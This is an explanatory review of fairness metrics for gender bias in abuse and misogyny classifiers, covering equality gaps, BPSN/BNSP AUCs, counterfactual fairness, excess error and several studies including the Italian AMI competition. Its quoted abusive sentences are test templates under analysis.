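Average equality gap = P(score with term > score without term) − ½

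It runs from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither text is more likely to score higher, and a positive value means that the term tends to go with higher scores. In the sketch, harmless texts with "woman" score higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, so the negative gap is 15/16 − 1/2 = 0.44, and the positive gap is the same. (Borkan and colleagues also define the gap as an area between curves, but the integral they print has the opposite sign.)

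The gaps can show a difference that the AUCs don't. If "woman" raised scores by only 0.05, the gaps would be positive, but all three AUCs would be 1 because every abusive text would still outscore every harmless one. Such a small shift would cause no extra mistakes about women if a site chose a good threshold, but it might if the threshold were slightly lower.

Borkan and colleagues tested the measures on simulated scores with different faults. In one simulation, the classifier was bad at separating abusive from harmless texts within the subgroup. The subgroup AUC was low, and the gaps were 0.48 for harmless texts and −0.48 for abusive ones. If the subgroup were texts about women, harmless texts would get scores that are too high and abusive ones scores that are too low, so both errors could harm women.

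In another simulation, none of the five measures detected a difference between the subgroup and the background. The subgroup's scores had the same averages as the background's but were more spread out, though not enough for the scores of harmless and abusive texts to overlap. Error rates can still differ. With a high threshold, for example, the classifier may miss more abusive texts in the subgroup because more of them have unusually low scores. A gap of zero guarantees equal error rates at some threshold, but not necessarily at the one a site uses.

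The meaning of all five measures also depends on the background sentences. In the Dixon set, the background for "female" contains sentences about men, Muslims, gay people and many others. In the Nozza set, it contains sentences with other words for women. A low BPSN AUC for "women" there shows that harmless sentences with "women" outscore misogynous sentences with those other words.

### Back to a single number

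Five measures for each of a dozen terms make 60 numbers, so researchers tend to summarise them again. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022), a paper on reducing bias without a list of identity terms, gives the average of each AUC over all terms. An average can hide a term that a classifier handles badly. If eleven terms had a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and "women" had 0.60, the average would be 0.92.

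Nozza and colleagues used a "weighted bias score" that Jigsaw had introduced for a public competition. It combines the overall AUC with averages of the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs. For those averages they used a power mean, which gives more weight to low values. The power mean of N values is

((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N)^(1/p)

with p = −5. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.70, but their power mean is 0.57, so a classifier cannot easily make up for one bad term with several good ones.

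How much retraining appears to help can depend on the measure and the type of average used. When Nozza and colleagues retrained their classifier with extra harmless tweets, the weighted score barely moved with the power mean (0.594 to 0.593) but rose from 0.641 to 0.654 with the ordinary average. The FPED fell by 45%, from 17.49 to 9.61. The weighted score also mixes the two errors with overall accuracy, so it is a poor guide to whether women are being over-moderated or under-protected.

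### Comparing versions of the same sentence

The measures above pool all the sentences that contain a given term. Other measures use the fact that a template produces several versions of the same sentence.

One of them is counterfactual token fairness, which Garg, Perot and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. They replace the identity term in a text with another and compare the two scores. If f(x) is the score of the original text and f(x′) is the score of the altered one, the classifier is fair to within a tolerance ε when

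|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every such replacement. The average of these differences over many texts gives a measure of how much the classifier depends on identity terms.

Suppose a classifier gives "You are a great wife" a score of 0.55 and "You are a great husband" a score of 0.30. The gap is 0.25, regardless of the threshold for classifying a sentence as hateful. The calculation doesn't require labeled sentences, so it also works on real comments, as long as they still make sense when one term is replaced with the other.

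Without labels, the difference between the scores of two paired sentences cannot show which score is wrong. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has the same weakness. A classifier that gave 0.95 to both sentences in a harmless pair would have a difference of zero, although it was wrong about both. If "You are a disgusting wife" scored 0.99 and the version with "husband" scored 0.80, the difference would be 0.19, although a site with a threshold of 0.5 would correctly flag both. The method also doesn't suit the abusive half of a misogyny test, because swapping the gender there changes the correct label.

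*Same Sentence, Different Construct* measures mistakes instead of scores. Its researchers asked four large language models to label sentences "hateful" or "non-hateful", so they had no threshold to choose. They used 421 templates from HateCheck that exist for all seven of its groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Their measure, excess error, is how much more often a model gets a template wrong for one group than for the other six:

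Δ(g) = (1/n) Σₜ [e(t, g) − (1/6) Σₕ e(t, h)]

Here e(t, g) is 1 if the model misclassifies template t when it names group g, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the six other groups h, and n is the number of templates. The researchers calculate Δ separately for the 325 hateful templates, which gives an excess false negative rate, and for the 96 harmless ones, which gives an excess false positive rate.

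One of the hateful templates is "I really can't stand [group] like you". The model Hy4 labelled it as hateful for every group except women.

| Group | Error e | Average error of the other six groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Trans people | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Gay people | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Black people | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Disabled people | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| Muslims | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
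| Immigrants | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

Averaged over 325 templates, this one mistake raises the excess false negative rate for women by 0.31 percentage points and lowers the excess rate for each other group by 0.05 points.

Unlike FNED, excess error has a sign that shows which group is worse off. For the two genders in the first table, the same calculation gives an excess false positive rate of +20 points for female terms and −20 for male ones, while the FPED is 0.20. With seven groups, the two measures are still closely related. A group's distance from the overall rate is six sevenths of its excess error, because the overall rate includes the group itself.

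The seven differences always add up to zero, so excess error only measures how a model's errors on one group compare with its errors on the others. Hy4 gets −1/6 for trans people on this template, although it handled that sentence the same way as most of the others. If it had missed the template for all seven groups, every difference would be zero, even though it would still have missed the hatred of women. The plain false negative rate is therefore needed to measure how much hatred a model misses.

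When all groups appear in the same templates, the formula gives the same result as subtracting the average error rate of the other six groups from the rate for women. Its advantage is that it leaves out templates that exist for only some groups, such as those with reclaimed slurs. Keeping the versions of a template together also lets the researchers estimate how much the result depends on the choice of templates. With 96 harmless templates, one more false positive on women raises their excess rate by about a percentage point.

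## Do abuse classifiers flag harmless sentences because they mention women?

Some do, and whether a classifier does seems to depend mostly on its training data. When Park and colleagues trained classifiers on sexist tweets, the classifiers flagged harmless sentences with female terms far more often than the same sentences with male terms. When they trained the same kinds of classifier on tweets labelled for abuse in general, the difference almost disappeared.

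### Sexist tweets against abusive tweets

The sexism set had about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. Its creators searched Twitter for terms that often accompany sexism, such as "feminazi", and experts labelled the results. The general set had about 60,000 tweets, which crowdworkers sorted into four categories. Park and colleagues counted "abusive" and "hateful" tweets as abusive (18.5% of the total) and "spam" and "none" as harmless.

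They trained three types of neural network on each set. A convolutional network (CNN) detects telling phrases of three to five words and keeps the strongest match. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) processes the words in order and updates a running summary. The third type is a GRU that processes the words in both directions and has "attention", which means it learns how much weight to give each word.

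Each network receives words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Park and colleagues either started with random numbers, so that the network had to learn every word from the tweets, or used ready-made vectors, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. They used two ready-made sets: fastText, trained on Wikipedia, and word2vec, trained on Google News. For each set of tweets, they trained all nine combinations of three networks and three kinds of starting vectors ten times each.

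All the classifiers did well on held-out tweets from their own dataset, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91 on the sexism data and 0.92 to 0.96 on the general data. They did much worse on the 1,152 template sentences.

| Network and word vectors | Sexism data: template AUC | FPED | FNED | General data: template AUC | FPED | FNED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, random | 0.572 | 0.249 | 0.261 | 0.893 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
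| CNN, fastText | 0.620 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| CNN, word2vec | 0.635 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.999 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
| GRU, random | 0.536 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.850 | 0.010 | 0.036 |
| GRU, fastText | 0.661 | 0.284 | 0.312 | 0.997 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| GRU, word2vec | 0.633 | 0.254 | 0.301 | 0.997 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| GRU with attention, random | 0.586 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.914 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
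| GRU with attention, fastText | 0.639 | 0.365 | 0.324 | 0.998 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| GRU with attention, word2vec | 0.631 | 0.306 | 0.315 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

On the sexism data, the FPED, here the gap between the two genders' false positive rates, ranged from 14 to 37 percentage points. If 288 of the 576 sentences for each gender were harmless, the worst classifier flagged about 105 more harmless sentences for one gender than for the other. On the general data, the largest gap was 4.5 points, or about 13 sentences.

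Park and colleagues write that in all experiments the bias was "towards female identity words", but they don't define the phrase. They attribute the bias to female words appearing often in sexist tweets and to a shortage of harmless examples, so they must mean that a female word made the classifiers more likely to call a sentence sexist. This would cause more false positives for sentences about women and more false negatives for sentences about men. The table fits that reading, because the FNED is about as large as the FPED in every row for the sexism data.

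Park and colleagues did not publish the false positive rate for each gender. A gap of 37 points could mean that a classifier flagged 40% of harmless sentences about women and 3% of those about men, or 90% and 53%. The second classifier would be useless for both, which would be a bigger problem than its gender gap.

On the sexism data, the GRU with random vectors had the smallest gap, but it was also the closest to guessing. A classifier that responds to hardly anything in a sentence won't respond much to "woman" either. The other two classifiers with random vectors had the next lowest template AUCs and the next smallest gaps. The small gaps on the general data are more convincing evidence of low bias, because those classifiers could tell the harmless sentences from the abusive ones.

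### Why the data mattered more than the network

The choice of training data affected the FPED more than the choice of network did. For any one type of word vector, switching networks changed the FPED on the sexism data by at most 0.113. Switching the training data, with the network and vectors fixed, changed it by 0.126 to 0.360.

The network had some effect. Park and colleagues point out that the CNN and the GRU with attention had larger false positive gaps on the sexism data than the plain GRU. Both can let a single word dominate the result, which helps them find insults but can also give "woman" too much weight. This pattern disappeared on the general data, where the plain GRU had the largest gap in both comparisons that used ready-made vectors. Focusing on single words seems to do harm only when the training data make the wrong words look informative.

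On the sexism data, every network had a larger gap with ready-made word vectors than with random ones. Park and colleagues connect this to earlier research that found gender stereotypes in such vectors. A simpler possible explanation is that ready-made vectors place "wife" and "girlfriend" close to "woman", so whatever a classifier learns about one of these words carries over to the others, even if they are rare in the tweets. Either way, the vectors can't be the main cause, because classifiers using the same fastText vectors had gaps of 0.284 to 0.365 on the sexism data but only 0.001 to 0.018 on the general data.

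Park and colleagues suggest that the general tweets gave different results because there were more of them, their classes were more balanced and they were collected more systematically. The second explanation is puzzling because the sexism set was the more balanced one, with 33% of it labelled sexist, while 18.5% of the general tweets were labelled abusive. The other two are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them because both changed at once. Training on a random 18,000 of the general tweets would have helped to separate them.

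The two data sets also have different labels, which made the test easier for the general classifiers, because many of the abusive template sentences are rude without being sexist. If words such as "disgusting" have little effect on a sexism classifier's score, the identity term has more influence on it. The sexism classifiers did treat harmless sentences about women differently, which is a real fault, but the contrast between the data sets probably exaggerates how much less biased the general tweets are.

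Template AUCs of 0.995 or more also mean that nearly every abusive sentence scored higher than nearly every harmless one. It is less certain how the general classifiers would treat a sentence without a strong clue such as "great" or "disgusting".

### Adding gender-neutral terms

Sobhani and colleagues ran a similar experiment five years later with a third group of sentences, in which "spouse", "parent" and "they" took the place of "wife", "mother" and "she". They used one network, which reads in both directions and starts with word2vec vectors, and trained it on three sets of tweets:

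- about 17,000 tweets labelled sexist, racist or neither, which overlap heavily with Park's sexism data
- about 100,000 tweets from the same general abuse collection that Park and colleagues used
- 8,305 tweets from a collection labelled for hate speech and offensive language, half of them abusive

Gender-neutral words are rare in such tweets, so they first ran a program that rewrites gendered language, for instance changing "she is an actress" to "they are an actor". They applied it to 60% of the tweets it could change. This affected only a small share of the training data, but the classifiers still learned from slightly different text than Park's did.

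They measured bias with the AUCs that Borkan and colleagues had proposed. The background for each gender is the sentences about the other two.

| Training data | Terms | BPSN AUC (low means more false positives) | BNSP AUC (low means more missed abuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist and racist tweets | Female | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| | Male | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| | Neutral | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| General abuse | Female | 0.98 | 0.99 |
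| | Male | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Neutral | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Female | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| | Male | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Neutral | 0.88 | 0.83 |

Female terms made false positives more likely on two of the three data sets. The classifier trained on the sexist and racist tweets scored an abusive sentence with a male or gender-neutral term above a harmless sentence with a female term only 58% of the time. It was also better at catching abuse of women than abuse of anyone else. We would expect this if female words raise all scores, and it supports the reading of "towards female identity words" given above. Female terms made almost no difference on the general data.

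Sobhani and colleagues also report average equality gaps and seem to misinterpret them. The gaps for female terms on the sexist and racist tweets are −0.16 for abusive sentences and −0.15 for harmless ones, which they describe as a downward shift in scores. But their formula is one half minus the share of pairs in which the female sentence scores higher, so a negative gap means that female sentences score higher more often, in about 65% of pairs for the harmless ones. A downward shift would also have produced fewer false positives for women, which contradicts their BPSN result.

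The third data set had about half as many tweets as the sexist and racist set, but it showed a smaller gap between women and men. Its BPSN AUC was 0.12 lower for women than for men, compared with 0.21 lower in the larger set. A shortage of tweets is evidently not the main cause of the bias, although more tweets might still help.

These AUCs measure how each classifier ranked the sentences, not how many harmless sentences about women it flagged, but the published accuracies put an upper limit on that number. The classifier trained on sexist and racist tweets labelled 91% of the harmless template sentences correctly and flagged the other 9%. A third of the harmless sentences were about women, so even if all the false positives were among them, the false positive rate for women would be 27%. The limit is 15% for the hate speech and offensive language data and under 4% for the general data. At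 the threshold used, the first classifier flagged few sentences of any kind and missed 63% of the abusive ones. A site that lowered the threshold to catch more abuse could expect many more false positives on women.

Gender-neutral terms produced much the same results as male ones. Sobhani and colleagues looked for an explanation in the word vectors and found that 10 of 13 neutral words, including "child", "parent" and "spouse", were closer to "he" than to "she". This may partly explain the result, but the classifier may also have learned to treat female words as a sign of abuse and learned nothing in particular about male or neutral ones.

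### A larger language model, two training sets

Google's language model BERT represents each word in the context of its sentence, which might make a classifier built on it less likely to flag a sentence because of a single word. In *Fine-Grained Fairness Analysis of Abusive Language Detection Systems with CheckList*, Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli (2021) trained one BERT classifier on the general abuse collection and another on 4,000 tweets labelled as misogynous or not, then tested both with sentences from hand-written templates.

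| Test | General abuse classifier: failures | Misogyny classifier: failures |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements such as "Jane is feminist" | 0% | 76.5% |
| Jobs stereotyped as female replaced with jobs stereotyped as male | 0% | 62% |
| Jobs stereotyped as male replaced with jobs stereotyped as female | 0% | 0% |
| One gender identity or sexual orientation replaced with another | 100% | 54% |

The first row is a false positive rate. The misogyny classifier flagged about 153 of 200 harmless statements that someone was a feminist, while the general classifier flagged none. But the statements included "John is feminist" as well as "Jane is feminist". If half of them had male names, the misogyny classifier must have flagged at least 53 statements about men. The word "feminist" probably triggered the flags, so the errors reflect the topics of the training tweets more than the mention of women.

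The job tests are harder to interpret. A failure is any change in prediction when one job replaces another, so the 62% failure rate does not show which version the classifier flagged or whether women fared worse than men. Marchiori Manerba and Tonelli suggest that the classifier had learned a negative association with women in positions of responsibility, which is possible but not established by their figures.

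Overall, their tests show no effect of female terms on the general classifier and no clear direction of effect on the misogyny classifier. The general classifier still shouldn't be called unbiased, because it changed its prediction in every test case when, for example, "queer" replaced "asexual" (last row of the table).

Park et al., Sobhani et al. and Marchiori Manerba et al. all found little or no gender effect after training on general abuse, but all three used tweets from the same collection. The result held for several kinds of network, from a small CNN to BERT, so it is good evidence about that collection. It is much weaker evidence that training on general abuse avoids gender bias, because a different general collection with more arguments about women could give a different result.

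### Thirty-six combinations and no direction

Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, asked whether the way a program turns text into numbers affects gender bias. They paired each of six methods with each of six classification algorithms and trained every combination on three sets of tweets, for 108 results. The simplest method, term frequency, counts how often each word appears in a tweet. TF-IDF does the same but gives more weight to words that appear in few tweets. The others use ready-made word vectors (GloVe and fastText) or language models (BERT and its successor RoBERTa).

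Their test set is also the largest described in this section, with 10,728 sentences, 2,952 of them harmless. It combines templates from an earlier gender study with those of HateCheck, and fills them all with 12 female and 12 male terms, from "woman" and "man" to "aunt" and "uncle".

They divided the FPED by the number of terms, so it gives the average distance between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate. The results ranged from 0 to 0.263, compared with 0.183 for Park's worst result. Some combinations therefore produced classifiers that treated the terms very unevenly. The table shows two of the algorithms after training on sexist and racist tweets.

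| Text representation | FPED, logistic regression | FPED, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | 0.092 | 0.212 |
| TF-IDF | 0.184 | 0.209 |
| GloVe | 0.251 | 0.078 |
| fastText | 0.232 | 0.094 |
| BERT | 0.112 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa | 0.070 | 0.055 |

Nascimento and colleagues conclude that the simple counting methods led to more bias than the others. This is true of the decision tree, which can base a decision on whether one particular word is present. But with logistic regression, term frequency did better than GloVe, fastText and BERT. The language models did well in both columns and usually had low FPEDs in the rest of the experiment too.

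Nascimento and colleagues did not publish separate rates for female and male terms, so these results don't show that women were worse off. A value of 0.25 could come from a large gap between female and male terms, or from a large gap between the pair "woman" and "man" and the pair "aunt" and "uncle". Their only direct comparison is an example from an earlier model, which gave a harmless sentence a hate score of 0.13 with "man" and 0.40 with "woman". With a threshold of 0.5, neither version would be flagged.

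None of the classifiers did much better than guessing which sentences were hateful. Averaged over the identity terms, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.57 for all 108 results. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the HateCheck sentences, many of which were designed to confuse classifiers. They also removed very common words before classification, which may have lowered the scores further, because lists of such words often include "not". If theirs did, the harmless template "We should not let [identity term] suffer" lost the word that makes it harmless.

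As in Park's experiment, the lowest FPED did not indicate a good classifier. XGBoost had an FPED of exactly zero on all three data sets when it used word counts or TF-IDF. When trained on the sexist and racist tweets with word counts, it had a respectable AUC of 0.83 on held-out tweets but only 0.50 on the templates. It made the same proportion of errors for every term because the choice of term did not affect its predictions, but apparently little else in the sentences affected them either.

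Unlike in Park's experiment, the choice of training data made little difference to the range of results. The highest FPED was between 0.237 and 0.263 for each of the three sets. However, none of them was the general abuse collection. Two consisted of tweets found by searching for words linked to hate, and the third was specifically about hatred of women and immigrants. The search terms for the sexist and racist tweets included "WomenAgainstFeminism", "notallmen" and "gamergate" as well as "feminazi", so classifiers trained on those tweets unsurprisingly have trouble with ordinary sentences about women.

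### Few recent tests compare women with men

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 compare female and male terms in harmless sentences, and most of the figures are scores or score differences rather than false positive rates. Hartmann and colleagues' audit of commercial moderation services is the closest to Park's design. They used Dixon's templates and 34 neutral pairs of their own, replacing each marginalised group in a sentence with the corresponding dominant one. The swap had a much smaller effect for female terms than for "gay".

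The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* reports scores from Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, for unfinished sentences from HONEST. HONEST is a collection of prompts for testing whether language models complete sentences about women and men in hurtful ways. Perspective gave "The women are meant to be" a toxicity score of 0.235 and "The males are meant to be" a score of 0.113. The survey also reports higher median scores for female terms across several kinds of toxicity.

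The survey attributes the difference to the wording of the prompts, but if both genders appear in the same frames, Perspective must also respond differently to the identity terms. That response may not be wrong, since "The women are meant to be" sounds like the start of a sexist remark. The comparison is also imperfect because "males" is not the natural counterpart of "women". A better matched pair had a smaller difference, with insult scores of 0.081 for "The mother is a" and 0.062 for "The father is a". All of these scores are below 0.5, so a site using that threshold would flag none of the sentences.

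*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests Dutch classifiers with short templates such as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". It measures counterfactual token fairness, which does not show whether a classifier flags sentences about women more often than sentences about men.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that large language models' false positive rates for women were between 1.2 percentage points lower and 1.4 points higher than for six other groups that are often targets of hate. This comparison does not include men.

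## What do template tests show when the task is to detect misogyny?

Most misogynous texts mention women, so words such as "woman" and "wife" are common in the abusive half of the training data. A misogyny classifier has to learn that these words show who a text is about, not whether it is hateful.

The tweets labelled "not misogynous" can make this harder. Lees, Sorensen and Kivlichan (2020), in *Jigsaw @ AMI and HaSpeeDe2*, ran a ready-made toxicity model on Italian tweets that people had labelled for misogyny. Its toxicity score had an AUC of only 0.40 and its profanity score 0.29, so the misogynous tweets usually scored lower than the rest. Many of the other tweets must have been rude about someone else. One example from Fersini and colleagues is "@chiellini sei una cagna", which calls a male footballer a bitch. If both groups contain many insults, rude words do little to tell them apart,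 and a classifier is more likely to rely on whether a text mentions a woman.

### Differences between words for women

Nozza and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,000 English tweets from a 2018 competition. It correctly classified 72% of 1,000 held-out tweets, two percentage points more than the competition's winner. Its AUC was 0.717 on those tweets but only 0.634 on the template sentences.

Its error rates also varied among the words for women. After correction for the ten training runs, a word's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 15 percentage points on average, and its false negative rate by 17. Each word appeared in 61 harmless and 61 misogynous sentences, so chance would explain a difference of only about 5 points. The test included no words for men, so these results don't measure a gap between women and men.

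Most of the weakness on templates may have little to do with which word for women a sentence contains. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* reports that a BERT classifier trained on the same tweets ranked a misogynous sentence above a harmless one 71% of the time when both contained the same word for women, and 67% of the time when the words differed. Differences between the words lowered the score by about 4 points, but it was already 29 points below perfect when the word was the same. Nozza and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own model, which separated misogynous from harmless sentences poorly for most of the words.

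Judging from its F1 scores, the BERT classifier flagged about 75% of the misogynous sentences and 56% of the harmless ones. A site could hardly use a classifier that flags more than half of harmless sentences about women, whatever the cause.

### The AMI competition

In 2020, EVALITA, a campaign that evaluates language-processing software for Italian, held a competition called Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), which included a template test. The organisers, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, gave the teams 5,000 labelled tweets and 2,014 labelled template sentences for training, then tested the classifiers on 1,000 new tweets and 1,908 new template sentences. Half of the sentences in each template set were misogynous.

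The test sentences used the singular and plural of nine Italian words for women, including "donna" (woman), "casalinga" (housewife) and "nonna" (grandmother). Each of the 18 forms appeared in 106 sentences. As in the English set, there were no words for men.

Four teams entered 11 runs, and the organisers added a simple baseline.

| Team | Type of classifier | Trained on template sentences? | Scores |
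|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, second run | BERT | Yes, and on Wikipedia sentences | 0.882 |
| PoliTeam | Sentence vectors and word lists, combined | Yes | 0.818 |
| PoliTeam | Sentence vectors only | Yes | 0.814 |
| fabsam | Convolutional network | Yes | 0.705, 0.702, 0.691 |
| PoliTeam | Word counts and word lists | Yes | 0.694 |
| Jigsaw, first run | BERT | No | 0.649 |
| MDD | Logistic regression on word counts | Not stated | 0.613, 0.601, 0.601 |
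| Baseline | Support vector machine on word counts | Not stated | 0.602 |

Jigsaw's model had already been trained on a billion online comments and on toxicity labels in several languages. For each run, the team trained models on different parts of the data and combined their predictions by voting. For the second run, they added the organisers' template sentences and about 11,000 sentences from Italian Wikipedia that contained the test's words for women. They labelled all the Wikipedia sentences as not misogynous.

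### What the score measured

The organisers' overview and EVALITA's *Evaluation Metrics* page both print this formula for the score:

Score = ½ AUC(tweets) + ½ · (1/N) Σₛ [subgroup AUC(s) + BPSN AUC(s) + BNSP AUC(s)]

Here s is a word for women and N is the number of such words. This formula cannot have produced the published scores. It adds three AUCs for each word but divides only by N, so a perfect classifier would score 2 and guessing would score 1, which would mean that every entrant did worse than guessing. Dividing by 3N instead gives 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, which fits the results.

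The corrected score has a more serious problem: it does not measure differences between the words at all. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2020), in *Automatic Misogyny Identification Task Guidelines*, told teams to submit a 0 or 1 for each sentence instead of a score. With such labels, an AUC is simply the average of two shares, the misogynous sentences that the classifier catches and the harmless ones that it passes. Every word appears in equally many sentences of each kind, so all three AUCs, once averaged over the words, equal the classifier's accuracy on the whole template set. The tweets were also half misogynous, so the final score is just

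Score = ½ (accuracy on tweets + accuracy on templates)

A classifier that got every sentence with "nonna" wrong would score the same as one that spread the same number of mistakes evenly over all the words.

Published results for a Jigsaw model make it possible to check this. The F1 scores in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* imply an accuracy of 80.2% on the tweets and 49.5% on the templates. The average is 0.649, exactly the official score of Jigsaw's first run. (The paper lists the model as "debiased", but the numbers match the run without debiasing.)

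The first run did no better than guessing on the templates. It flagged about 71% of the misogynous sentences and 72% of the harmless ones, although it classified about 80% of tweets correctly. If the second run's accuracy on tweets stayed near 80%, it must have classified roughly 96% of the template sentences correctly. Its accuracy on tweets probably did stay near 80%, because Jigsaw's two runs had almost the same score, 0.738 and 0.741, in the part of the competition that used only tweets.

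### Training on template sentences

Jigsaw's improvement looks like a large reduction in bias, but Jigsaw added the template sentences and the Wikipedia sentences at the same time, so we can't tell from the two runs which of them helped. The organisers concluded that a mitigation strategy suited to the domain was a necessary step towards fair models.

PoliTeam's results suggest that training on the template sentences accounted for much of its score. In *PoliTeam @ AMI*, Attanasio and Pastor (2020) report training on the whole collection so that their model would learn the structure and form of the synthetic sentences. They used no Wikipedia sentences. Their best run made 229 mistakes on the 1,000 test tweets, which implies an accuracy of about 86% on the templates. The organisers credited the team's lists of misogynous words with reducing bias, but adding them to the sentence vectors raised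 the score by only 0.004.

Training on templates makes a high score hard to interpret, because a classifier can do well just by learning which verbs and adjectives appear in the misogynous sentences. The training and test sets may also have been very similar. The number of sentences in each is a multiple of 106, which would be the case if the organisers put 19 words into 106 templates for training and 18 words into the same templates for testing. Even if they wrote new templates for the test set, a classifier would still have been trained on sentences in the same short, unusual style.

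The training sentences could also actually reduce bias, since half of them were harmless sentences about women, which the tweets may have lacked. The test can't distinguish a reduction in bias from familiarity with the templates. That would require testing the trained classifier on harmless sentences about women written in a quite different style.

Training on templates helped some teams less than others. In *fabsam @ AMI*, Fabrizi (2020) also combined tweets and templates, but found that his network overfitted to the identity terms it saw in training. It did very well on tweets but misclassified many template sentences. Lees and colleagues, whose team won, thought judging a model only on synthetic data was "probably unwise".

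### Bias or unfamiliar words?

The organisers' analysis of the mistakes suggests a cause other than bias. Classifiers mislabelled about 48% of the sentences containing "malmenare" (beat up) or "seviziare" (torture). For example, they labelled "femmina dovrebbe essere seviziata" (a female should be tortured) as not misogynous. Both verbs are rare, so the classifiers had probably seen too few examples to learn that they describe violence.

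Because each verb appears with every word for women, these mistakes aren't evidence that a classifier treats one word differently from another. They still lower the score, which counts any mistake on a template as bias, so some of the apparent bias came from a limited vocabulary. Threats that a classifier misses for this reason still stay online, but the remedy is more examples of violent language, whereas bias against a word for women calls for more harmless sentences containing it.

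The organisers also report that about 39% of the predictions for "nonna" were wrong, and describe it as an unusual target. On its own, this figure is weak evidence that "nonna" was harder than the average word, because the error rate across all the template sentences may have been about the same. If the 11 runs classified about 77% to 80% of the tweets correctly on average, their scores imply that they got 36% to 39% of all the template sentences wrong.

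Jigsaw's results for individual words give better evidence. Lees and colleagues published AUCs for ten models. Nine did so well that the models must have been trained on template sentences. In those nine, the subgroup AUC for the plural "nonne" ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, while no other word's fell below 0.86. (They name "donna" as the problem word in the text, but their charts show "nonne".) The other two AUCs for "nonne" were usually low as well, so the models scored some harmless sentences containing the word too high and some misogynous ones too low. If the models had simply learned to associate the word with misogyny, it would have raised the scores of both kinds of sentence.

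It isn't obvious why "nonne" was so difficult. "Matrona" (matron) was even rarer in the Wikipedia sentences, appearing in 8 compared with 11 for "nonne", but caused no such trouble, and the singular "nonna" was easy for all nine models.

The tenth model had a clear but odd bias. It could not tell misogynous sentences from harmless ones, and it gave higher scores to plural words than to singular ones. The average BPSN AUC was 0.28 for the plurals and 0.66 for the singulars, so a harmless sentence was much more likely to outscore a misogynous one if it was about "women" than if it was about "a woman". This is an extreme case of the problem with mixing singular and plural words in one list.

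Some mistakes may also come from the rest of the sentence. The organisers' example for "nonna" is "nonne belle" (beautiful grandmothers). El Abassi and Nisioi (2020), in *MDD @ AMI*, noticed that most of the misogynous test tweets seemed to be remarks about body parts, probably posted under pictures. A classifier trained on similar tweets could easily learn to treat compliments on a woman's looks as misogyny, and so flag "nonne belle" because of the word "belle".

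Such a classifier might even be right, because the organisers' definition of misogyny includes objectification and stereotypes. The Italian set again labels "women should be protected" as harmless, which is doubtful because the sentence is close to what psychologists call "benevolent sexism", according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025). The abusive labels are questionable too. The organisers label "sporca" (dirty) followed by any word for women as misogynous, whereas *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), which describes a competition in detecting sexism, says annotators were wrong to label "This woman is just stupid" as sexist, because the insult has nothing to do with gender.

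### Three more classifiers without templates

In *Is My Model Biased?*, Godoy and Tommasel (2021) looked for the same problem without templates. They trained a separate random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on each of three collections: the English tweets that Nozza and colleagues had used, posts from social media and video platforms, and definitions from Urban Dictionary, a website where users define slang. They then gave each model single-word texts.

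This is like a template test with an empty template. The classifiers gave confident and wrong answers for single words. The forest trained on Urban Dictionary gave "woman" a 1.00 probability of being misogynous and "lesbian" 0.99. The one trained on tweets gave "female" 0.92 and "lady" 0.91.

On held-out texts, however, the forest trained on Urban Dictionary had a false positive rate of 8%, compared with 33% for the one trained on tweets. The held-out definitions came from the same source as the training data, so the low rate is weak evidence of how the classifier would treat harmless sentences about women that come from other sources.

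How much more often a word appeared in misogynous texts did not reliably predict whether it would have this effect. Godoy and Tommasel ranked words by how unevenly they were distributed between the two classes, and again by the forest's output for each word alone. For the tweets, only "bitch" was in the top five of both lists. A simple count may miss the words a classifier relies on, because a classifier can use several words together.

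They also retrained the forests without particular words. The table shows the effect on texts that contained the removed word.

| Collection and removed word | BPSN AUC before | BPSN AUC after | BNSP AUC before | BNSP AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, "women" | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Urban Dictionary, "woman" | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Removing the word "woman" lowered the BPSN AUC slightly. It should have raised it if the word had only been causing false positives. The BNSP AUC fell much more, which means that the forests became worse at recognising misogyny in texts containing the word. "Woman" evidently helps a classifier find misogyny even though it is not a sign of misogyny by itself, so hiding the word from the classifier is a poor solution.

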